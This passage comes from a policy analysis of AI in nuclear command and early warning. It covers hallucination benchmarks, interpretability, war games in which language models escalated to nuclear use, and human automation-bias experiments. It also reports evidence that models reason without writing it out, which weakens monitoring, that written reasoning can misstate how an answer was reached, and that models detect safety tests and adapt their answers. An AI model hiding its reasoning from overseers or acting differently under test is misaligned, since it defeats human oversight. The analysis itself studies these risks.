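The case is much weaker as evidence about AI errors. Su and colleagues report no malfunction, and the missile was aimed at the base. People had chosen a target beside a nuclear command centre, and a missile with older guidance would have left Pakistan the same few seconds to react. To blame AI, one would have to show that it selected the wrong target or sent the missile off course. Nazir and Imtiaz mention an Indian officer's claim that an AI targeting system used in the campaign was 94% accurate, and calculate that one strike in 17 might be wrong. But they do not say what the officer counted as accurate,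 or link the figure to this strike.

Generative AI contributed more directly to another danger in the same crisis. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. An Indian analyst who believed the recording might have reported that Pakistan was preparing its weapons, and a leader might then have read an ambiguous radar signal as an attack. Nazir and Imtiaz give no evidence that any analyst or leader was misled in this way.

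Limits on AI inside NC3 would not have stopped the missile or the recording. Su and colleagues think the strike may even give Pakistan a strong incentive to add AI to its own warning and response systems, to make better use of those seconds. An agreement not to attack targets near nuclear command centres would address the cause more directly, whatever technology guided the missile.

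## Whether newer models have outgrown the faults

Saltini wrote in her 2025 brief that progress might resolve some of the limitations she described and create others that nobody could yet predict. To some extent both have happened. The best language models of late 2026 make up fewer facts than those of a year earlier, but their reasoning has become harder to follow. Nearly all the new evidence concerns language models, so it is more relevant to a system that advises a president than to the missile detector of 2029.

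### Fewer guesses

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets zero for declining to answer. Net scores range from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. The true improvement is probably larger, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

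The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. It declined or partly answered the rest of the questions it did not get right.

A model can answer many questions correctly and still guess badly on others. The table compares two leading models, and its approximate figures are derived from the published scores.

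| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | About 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | About 5% | About 22% |
| Declined or partly right | About 36% | About 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | About 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, has the highest accuracy on the test. But on about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer rather than declining to answer. An intelligence officer might well prefer a less accurate model that guesses less often. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second for accuracy, but that ranking doesn't show how often either guesses.

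### Why models guess, and what reduces it

The leading explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model that has not learned the date can only produce a plausible-looking one.

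Their proof compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Take a mixture of half true and half false statements, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The rate at which the model generates errors is then at least

2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make, and δ measures how far its probabilities are out of line with the training text. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the second term is tiny. The third is usually small after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that sorts true birthdays from false ones badly must therefore also invent many of them, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

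A related result gives a rough minimum for the hallucination rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays after this first stage. Many facts that matter in a nuclear crisis also appear only once, such as the date of a naval drill mentioned in a single report.

Developers then train the model further, often partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess after this stage because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They want the main tests to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty, and they doubt that adding a few hallucination tests would change much while the main tests still reward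 guessing.

If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). On the Artificial Analysis test, where k is 1, a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A military test could set k at 99, so that answering would raise the expected score only above 99%. That would help only if the model's confidence were accurate, and a model can be confidently wrong about a situation unlike anything in its training.

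It also helps to have software ask a model the same question in several ways and flag answers that disagree. Further training on new information is less dependable. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which such training first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. That should worry any military that plans to keep updating a model with new intelligence.

This evidence partly supports Saltini's view that hallucination comes with statistical models. The proof covers a model that closely imitates its training text, but not every system a developer could build from one. A program that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. A developer can instead give up some helpfulness to get fewer false statements, as the difference between the two models in the table suggests.

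A model can also contradict the documents it is given, which a quiz of remembered facts doesn't measure. This is a problem for decision-support tools because they work mainly from documents that officials give them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests whether models follow a constraint stated in the question when familiar word associations point to a different answer. A model that associates submarines leaving port with preparations for war might overlook a report's statement that the movement is a scheduled drill.

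The newest models still fall short in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. A model can miss that standard without making anything up, so this is only indirect evidence about hallucination.

### Looking inside a finished model

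Saltini's objection that interpretability reduces performance applies mainly to models that engineers build to be transparent. If they restrict a missile detector to ten readable rules, for instance, it will miss patterns that a neural network would find. Inspecting a finished network doesn't reduce its performance, but it takes time and leaves some of the model unexplained.

Some inspection takes fairly few resources. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains signals of whether its answer is true. A separate program could read those signals and warn the user without altering the answer.

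More ambitious work tries to trace the steps that produce an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined a small commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that it internally represented "Texas" before it produced "Austin". When they replaced that internal pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This showed that the pattern had helped cause the original answer.

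They also found a mechanism behind some hallucinations. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people, but a familiar name switched this tendency off. That was useful if the model knew about the person, but if it knew only the name, it made up details. A warning tool could fail in a similar way if an event looked familiar but had an unfamiliar cause.

The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and explaining a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. Tools may have improved since, but they would have to become far faster to help an officer during an alarm. For now, inspection is useful mainly before a state installs a model or after something has gone wrong.

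A form of Saltini's trade-off would remain if a state refused to install any model its inspectors could not fully explain. The state would have to choose a smaller, simpler model and would lose performance because of its own rule, even though inspection itself does not reduce accuracy.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A person or a second program can check this text for mistakes, which is a rough substitute for examining the model's internal calculations. The check works only if the text contains the reasoning that produced the answer, and the Anthropic team found that it does not always do so. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one, although it had used a different method internally.

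The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that this substitute is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many properties that help overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one of the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

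A model that can do more reasoning without writing it out can also leave more out of its explanation. An LLM might judge a warning to be real because of one doubtful intelligence report and then write a memo that never mentions the report. A memo could still be honest and complete, but a reader would have less reason to assume so. Investigators trying to explain a mistake afterward would have the same problem.

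Overseers often use one advanced model to monitor another, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. In a command post, a monitor trained on the same data as the AI adviser might make the same errors. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. The institute is mostly concerned with agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, so its results apply less directly to a tool that only writes advice. Even so, this part of Saltini's case has become stronger since she made it.

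### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

The simulation by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues that Saltini cited as evidence of escalation dates from January 2024. The remark about wanting "peace in the world" came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, so it was a poor guide to commercial models even then. A second 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared LLMs with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

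Payne, who works at King's College London, has since tested newer models in longer games, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

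The game also gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the player who made the move knew it was an accident.

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The counts below convert Payne's percentages.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
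|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

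GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won three-quarters of its games against other models. In one of these games, it showed restraint for most of the game and then chose a nuclear campaign "strictly limited to military targets", which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that it picked a lower level both times.

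The result about deadlines is the most worrying for nuclear advice, since a missile warning always comes with a deadline. It is also uncertain, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and the story may have caused part of the change. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models might behave differently. All three companies have since released more capable models.

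A more basic doubt is that a model that conceded nothing and escalated early may simply have understood how to win. Under the rules, the player who chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Nuclear combat destroyed forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the result of a turn. The prompts also described one of the leaders as a risk-taker who had staked his reputation on challenging the established order. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show that human players would have been more careful.

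However, the same rules produced very different results with different players. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

### What a game can show about an adviser

Payne's models played leaders, though he says no one proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions. A decision-support tool would suggest options to a person who might reject all of them, so the number of simulated wars is a poor estimate of how often using one would lead to a real war.

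Games are better for finding out what changes a model's advice. Evaluators could give a model the same warning file twice and add a deadline to only one copy. The deadline might reasonably change the recommended response, but it should not change the model's estimate of whether the missiles are real. Evaluators could also ask for a list of options and check whether it includes waiting. The models in Payne's games ignored the milder choices available to them, so an adviser built on a similar model might leave such choices off its list.

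The games also show that a model can state a sensible caveat and still make a poor recommendation. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then chose a strategic nuclear threat. Gemini wrote that an opponent's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted only another threat. A reviewer checking the text for signs of caution would have found them in both cases.

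The choice of supplier may matter too. Payne describes an earlier study he did with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's were highly cooperative and Anthropic's was flexible. Allies that bought AI advisers from different companies could get conflicting advice about the same warning.

Newer models make such tests harder to interpret. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a war game might become more cautious to satisfy its testers, or more aggressive because nobody can get hurt, and neither response would reveal much about the advice it would give in a real crisis.

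### Better on average, unknown in a crisis

Saltini worries most about rare events outside the training data, and a model can improve greatly on average without handling those events any better. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that an older model errs on 5% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones, for an overall error rate of about 5%. A newer model errs on only 1% of familiar inputs but still on 50% of unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate falls by nearly 80%, to about 1%, but the newer model is no safer in the cases that matter most.

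Benchmarks can't easily show whether newer models have outgrown these faults. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests that found 2% to 42% of their questions were invalid. Even a test with 2% invalid questions is too imprecise to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 questions from one that fails once in 10,000. A test with fewer invalid questions would still cover only the kinds of question its writers thought of.

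The progress on hallucination is a partial answer. A model that declines to answer when it lacks the facts could also be safer in unfamiliar situations, since officers would know to rely on other sources. But it would have to detect that the situation is unfamiliar, which is easy with an obscure legal question and much harder with a submarine drill that resembles an attack. The evidence so far shows that developers can train models to decline factual questions they can't answer, but not that a warning system would decline to give a judgement when its sensors showed something that looked like a salvo.

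### Could any system be fully interpretable?

Saltini's 2023 report sets the condition that a model be "entirely interpretable". A short set of written rules could meet it, and a small statistical model with few variables might too. But the moratorium applies to LLMs and other foundation models, and no current method comes close to explaining one of those completely. The condition may even be getting harder to meet, since each new generation can do more without writing out its steps.

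The requirement that developers solve the technological risks is no easier to meet if it means that a model must never hallucinate. A system could guarantee that only by identifying and declining every doubtful question.

Human advisers are not entirely interpretable either. Nobody could have fully reconstructed why Petrov distrusted his screen in 1983. People and models still differ, because colleagues can question an officer, and one officer's mistake doesn't automatically recur in every command post. But the comparison suggests that complete explanation is the wrong test. Negotiators could ask for something narrower, for example that inspectors can identify which features of the data trigger an alarm and predict how the system will respond to events it has not encountered. A specialised missile detector might meet that standard one day. An LLM that advises on retaliation is much further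 from it, because it can take in almost any document and answer almost any question.

### Results that should change minds

Saltini and other sceptics should soften their position if a detector passes a test written by outsiders. Specialists could assemble several hundred strange but harmless events, such as odd drills, falling debris and rare atmospheric effects, mix in realistic launches, and keep them all hidden from the developers before the test. If a detector caught the launches and raised no false alarm in 300 harmless events, its false-alarm rate on events of that kind would probably be below 1%. That would not come close to meeting the numerical limit that Saltini and Pan proposed, but it would undermine the claim that such models fail as soon as they encounter unfamiliar situations.

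Opacity could be tested with a different experiment, in which one team hides a flaw in a model, such as a heat pattern that always produces a launch warning, and a second team of inspectors looks for it with interpretability tools. If inspectors regularly found such flaws without hints, a state would have much less reason to wait for a complete explanation of how the model works. If they usually missed them, even a long record of good performance would give little assurance that a model had not been tampered with.

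Supporters of AI in early warning, such as Messmer, should reconsider if error rates on unfamiliar events stayed flat over several generations of models while average scores kept rising. They would then have no good reason to expect better models to solve the problem. They should also give up on a neural network if a program with fixed rules did just as well on the same events, because officers could read the rules.

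The most telling result for an LLM adviser would be instability. Evaluators could change a detail that should not matter, such as the order of two reports or the name of a fictional country, and see whether the recommended response changed. If it often did, supporters would have to explain why a leader should hear the advice at all. Sceptics would have to stop calling the advice arbitrary if it stayed the same through thousands of such changes, though it could still be consistently bad.

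## Whether people catch the errors in the time they have

No test has yet shown that a warning model would recognise an event unlike its training data, so a state that installs one has to rely on people to catch its mistakes. During a nuclear alarm, they would have only minutes to do so. Some people accept wrong output because of automation bias, while others reject good output because it came from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

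### The ELN's exercises

Saltini's 2023 report drew on two tabletop exercises with analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and company representatives from the five NPT nuclear-weapon states. They explored how a crisis might develop if one side believed its adversary had put AI into NC3. Many participants went back to traditional systems, which Saltini links to the overwhelming amount of data that AI added. She also found that trust in the AI depended on what it recommended. A leader who leans towards escalation might welcome aggressive advice that a more cautious leader would ignore. Younger participants were the most inclined to trust the outputs, perhaps because they were more used to the technology. She gives no counts, so these are observations about one group of experts rather than measured effects.

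This kind of selective trust defeats the purpose of a second opinion. If a leader accepts an AI's assessment only when it agrees with their own, the assessment can make them more certain but can't correct their mistakes.

Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's 2026 workshop came from the ELN's network of young leaders and included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. They worked in groups through the same crisis three times on a "digital twin", an early prototype that simulated high-level nuclear decisions. In the first round they had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions. The second round added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption. The third kept all of these and added AI-based warnings about where bias might enter a decision, without any recommendations.

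Participants identified seven biases that matter in a nuclear crisis:

- an illusion of control over escalation
- an assumption that the adversary acts in bad faith
- a belief that one's own posture is purely defensive
- a tendency to fill gaps in the data with expectations
- deference to the group or to senior people
- overconfidence
- worst-case thinking

Groups treated the AI's output as confirmation when it matched their expectations and were more likely to set it aside when it contradicted those expectations. Few recalled stopping to ask what the model's assumptions were or how they would notice an error in its output. Graphs and confidence intervals made the outputs look credible even when nobody could see the reasoning behind them. Some participants worried that a low estimated probability of war might tempt leaders to take bigger risks.

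Participants also thought that leaders would fear missing a real attack more than overreacting to a false one. Combined with selective trust, this fear would make the human check weakest when a state needs it most. Leaders who already expect an attack may accept a false alarm and ignore a correct all-clear.

The workshop can't show how large any of these effects is. Pogrebna and Paul don't report how many people took part or how the crisis ended in each round, so it is unclear whether the bias warnings helped. Every group took the rounds in the same order, so any improvement in the third might have come from practice. It is also unsurprising that participants found bias, because the organisers had asked them to look for it. Much of the evidence is what participants thought about how real leaders would behave.

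The report's main design principle is that a decision environment should expose bias. A support tool could present alternative explanations, make its users state their assumptions, or work through what would happen if they were wrong. Pogrebna and Paul think this would work only if the tool were transparent and the organisation cared about both the prediction and how people reached a decision. Participants wanted procedures that build in doubt, because objecting becomes socially harder once a group has started to agree. A command centre might, for example, assign one officer to argue that the alarm is false. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an article on personalist leaders and nuclear deterrence, makes similar recommendations, including that people explicitly consider why they might be wrong. Each of these steps takes time, and the workshop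 did not establish whether they are worth that time when a missile may be in the air.

### Controlled studies of wrong advice

The ELN's exercises could only describe whether people catch AI errors in the time they have, but experiments can measure it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

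People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. They changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance rather than error. They are still a reason to worry about officials who have used chatbots a little but never studied the system in front of them.

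Future officers did better than the public on the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Both groups averaged about 22 years old, so youth alone does not explain a readiness to trust machines, though the 2023 exercises might suggest it does.

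Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the two surveys were three years apart. The design also tested only whether people acted on a wrong recommendation, not whether they would notice an attack that the AI had missed.

The study's other main result is that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust much more common than excessive trust. But this figure may be too high. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so the whole group would have had about 519 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer, agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Counting those as rejections would greatly exaggerate distrust.

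Studies with chatbots have found much more deference. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave report three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants were given puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, and most could ask a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access also made people more confident, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

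The most relevant result for a warning centre may be that people with access to AI were less willing to admit they didn't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking about small visual details in films. They chose questions that their AI got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Access to the AI cut the share who declined from 36% to 6% in the first experiment, and from 44% to 3% in a repeat. In a later experiment, when no money was at stake, AI access raised average confidence from about 30 to 76, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

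In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared on screen unrequested, as a warning system's assessment would. With no money at stake, the share of participants who declined to answer fell from 35% without the advice to 1% with it. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, the share fell from 39% to 7%. The stakes therefore restored only a little of the caution that the AI had removed. "We can't tell yet" is often the right response to an ambiguous alarm, and an officer who gives it leaves the question open for their superiors.

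None of these people had trained for years on one system, as a warning officer has, and no lives depended on the film questions, so the percentages cannot be applied to a command post. In the aircraft studies, people had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and most then kept it, while in the puzzle study they could go straight to the chatbot. That difference in order may explain the gap between the aircraft and chatbot results, but the tasks differ too much to show that it does. It would still be an easy and useful precaution to have officers record their own reading of the sensor data before the AI's assessment appears, and to test whether they catch more planted errors that way.

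Feedback also helps. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, a small bonus and immediate notice of each mistake raised the share of wrong answers that people overruled from 20% to 42%. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* points out that weather forecasters are good at predicting rain over short periods because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Warning officers have never seen a real nuclear attack, so only exercises could teach them when to overrule a detector.

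Better models may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In an invented example, an old detector raises 100 false alarms and officers catch 90, so ten get through. A new detector raises only ten, but officers trust it more and catch just two, so eight get through and the danger is hardly reduced. The operator in Saltini's 2029 scenario had similar reason to trust the detector, which had caught every test launch for four years.

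### Petrov, Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Messmer recounts that Petrov reported no attack during the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and received an official reprimand for breaking protocol. The case shows that a person under severe pressure can catch a false alarm by using knowledge the machine doesn't have.

Petrov's case is a single success, famous because it ended well, so it does not show how often people would catch such errors. A report from him might also not have led to war, since his superiors would have had to believe it and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. His reasons for doubt were specific to that night, when the system was new and reported only a few missiles. Neither reason would have applied to the operator in the 2029 scenario, who faced an established system that reported a barrage.

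The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 had the opposite outcome. In two accidents, American Patriot air-defence batteries fired on friendly aircraft, killing three people. Messmer notes that people were in the loop both times. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe were partly at fault, but so was an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The crews' organisation had therefore shaped their response before the aircraft appeared.

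These accidents show that a person with the authority to stop a machine will not always do so. They are weaker evidence about nuclear warning. A Patriot battery defends a limited area against a nearby threat, while a report of a nuclear attack passes through several centres before it reaches a president, so more people get a chance to question it. The accidents also do not show how often other crews caught similar errors, because case studies are rarely written about shootdowns that were avoided.

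Kahn and colleagues describe the reverse mistake in the case of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. A general instruction to distrust the machine would have helped in 2003 but would not have prevented the 1988 disaster. Officers need evidence from outside the machine to tell whether its output is right.

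The evidence from more recent wars is disputed. Messmer mentions reports that operators had too little time to verify the targets Israel's Lavender system proposed in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think that early accounts of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, giving each operator more time would not have solved the problem, because commanders had set the tolerance for error.

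### Where the minutes go

The Congressional Research Service's figures give a rough idea of the time available. If the president takes ten minutes to decide during a Russian missile's 30-minute flight, roughly 20 remain to detect the launch, assess it, bring the president and advisers together, send an order and carry it out. A missile from a nearby submarine might arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave five for those same steps. Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds at Rawalpindi, too little time for anyone to check a machine's reasoning.

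AI can do little to speed up detection, because satellites already detect a launch soon after liftoff and software raises the alert. Larger time savings would have to come from combining sensor data and vetting a possible launch before officers inform their leaders. A language model might also shorten the briefing by summarising what each source shows, but it can't speed up the president's own thinking.

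Checking the AI uses up some of the time it saves. Officers have to read its assessment, compare it with data from the older sensors, and find out why if the two conflict. The table illustrates this with invented figures, in which assessment and the president's decision share 14 minutes.

| | No AI | AI agrees with the older sensors | AI contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the data | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
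| Checking the AI's result | None | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Left for the president | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 7 minutes |

If the AI contradicted the sensors in one alarm out of ten, the president would have 11.5 minutes on average, a gain of a minute and a half. But the president would lose three minutes in the alarms where the two conflicted, when the data were ambiguous and more time would help most. A trial that measured only the average would look successful despite this loss. Officers could avoid the loss by accepting the AI's answer without investigating the conflict, but they would be giving up the human check.

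Explanations also take time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions given alone with predictions accompanied by text from a language model. The most persuasive explanations made people respond much more slowly on average, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and varied a great deal between people, but it is still a reason not to assume that an AI which explains itself will save a leader time. The explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate overall. People distinguished best between right and wrong predictions when they saw no explanation.

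Supporters and critics of AI in early warning disagree about whether any minutes it saves would give leaders more time to decide. Messmer thinks they could. Writing for the European Leadership Network in July 2026, Gryazin warns that AI, together with cyber and space systems, can shorten decision time and make it harder to tell a malfunction from manipulated data or a deliberate attack. Saltini thinks either could happen, but warns that if both sides operate at machine speed, people may no longer be able to follow events, let alone control them.

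Both claims can be true, because a faster assessment does not determine when a leader has to act. If the deadline stays the same, the leader gains the time saved. But a commander could instead launch sooner, and a rival that expected this might shorten its own procedures. Some analysts cite the speed of hypersonic weapons in favour of AI. That speed is a reason to make the machine's part of the work faster, but it does not show that the person checking the result will have enough time.

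Neither Messmer nor Gryazin cites a timed trial in a warning centre. Shaw and Nave's second experiment offers indirect evidence. It gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. The table shows the share of correct answers. Frequent users consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on a puzzle without the chatbot | 47% | 33% |
| Frequent users, when the chatbot was right | 80% | 71% |
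| Frequent users, when it was wrong | 20% | 12% |

When the chatbot was right, its frequent users did better in 30 seconds than people without it did with unlimited time, which supports Messmer's hope. But when it was wrong, they did much worse than people who had no help, with or without a time limit. AI would therefore relieve time pressure during a nuclear alarm only if its assessment of that alarm were correct, and the officers have no way to know that in advance.

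The experiment also suggests that more time alone may not be enough. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time under the time limit and 75% of the time without one. The puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, but an officer often lacks the decisive fact. Extra minutes are therefore most likely to help if they bring in new evidence, such as data from a second sensor, a call to the other government, or the expected impact time passing without a strike.

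### Measures that preserve decision time

Most of Gryazin's remedies would give leaders more time in a crisis, whether or not the warning system uses AI. The strongest is de-alerting, because leaders who cannot launch within half an hour gain nothing by deciding within ten minutes.

De-alerting requires forces that would survive a real attack. It is also hardest to maintain in a serious crisis, when it matters most, because both sides would be tempted to restore their forces to full readiness, and each might take the other's preparations for the start of an attack. The officers of 2029 were months into a war, so their forces would probably have been back on alert.

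Hotlines offer new evidence as well as time. An American officer who doubted a report of Chinese missiles could have a colleague call Beijing and ask, but the Americans might not believe the answer. At the ELN's 2026 workshop, many participants assumed, even before the simulation began, that a conciliatory signal from an adversary would be a trick. A government that had really launched would also deny it, so a denial alone is weak evidence. It is more credible if the two sides have used the line before and found each other's information reliable. Gryazin therefore wants states to test hotlines regularly, create them where none exist, and keep their militaries in contact before tensions rise.

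Notifications help earlier, by giving a rival's analysts an innocent explanation for an exercise before their screens show something odd. Gryazin takes as his model the Vienna Document, agreed at the end of the Cold War, under which European and North American states exchange military information, announce major activities and consult when tensions rise. He suggests that an AI version could start with voluntary notices, which would help most in peacetime. China would have been very unlikely to tell the United States about its submarines' surfacing drills during a war over Taiwan.

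The experiments suggest that the label Gryazin wants on AI assessments would achieve little by itself. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants knew that their advice came from an AI and gave up their doubts anyway. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI and for a human analyst. But they did so in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. A useful label would therefore include how well the system has performed in conditions like the present ones, or note that this is unknown, as it would be for a detector in its first nuclear crisis.

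Gryazin also asks that officers have the authority to disregard an AI assessment, which is easy to grant formally. The people in Shaw and Nave's experiments were free to ignore the chatbot, and the Patriot crews were in the loop. Officers also have to believe that they can use their authority without ruining their careers, and Petrov's colleagues would have learned the opposite from his reprimand. A state could promise not to punish an officer who reports honest doubt about an alarm, even if the attack turns out to be real. That promise would be much easier to make if the state's forces did not depend on launching before the first warhead landed.

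## Whether a pause could be defined, agreed and verified

Few analysts have publicly judged Saltini's proposed moratorium. The most direct responses came in March 2024, when three specialists discussed her report with her at a panel that the ELN held with the VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. The centre's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), does not record the other speakers supporting or opposing the moratorium, but they raised problems that any pause would have to solve.

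Fei Su of SIPRI, who spoke about China, said states had no benchmarks for how much AI in NC3 was acceptable or which developments a rival might see as escalatory. Oleg Shakirov, who spoke about Russia, wanted the P5 to write a glossary of AI terms and argued that nobody could separate the technology from the politics between the states using it. Héloïse Fayet reported that French think-tank experts agreed France should not put AI into NC3, while French officials found the technology too new to judge. France might therefore have lost little by pausing, but its diplomats would have had no settled position to negotiate from.

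Other judgements concern similar proposals, not hers. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, in AI Frontiers, makes the sceptical argument that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree on human control because neither would ever have let an AI decide on a launch. A pause would be harder to agree on, because armed forces do want AI in some of the warning and planning tools it would cover.

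### Which systems would have to stop

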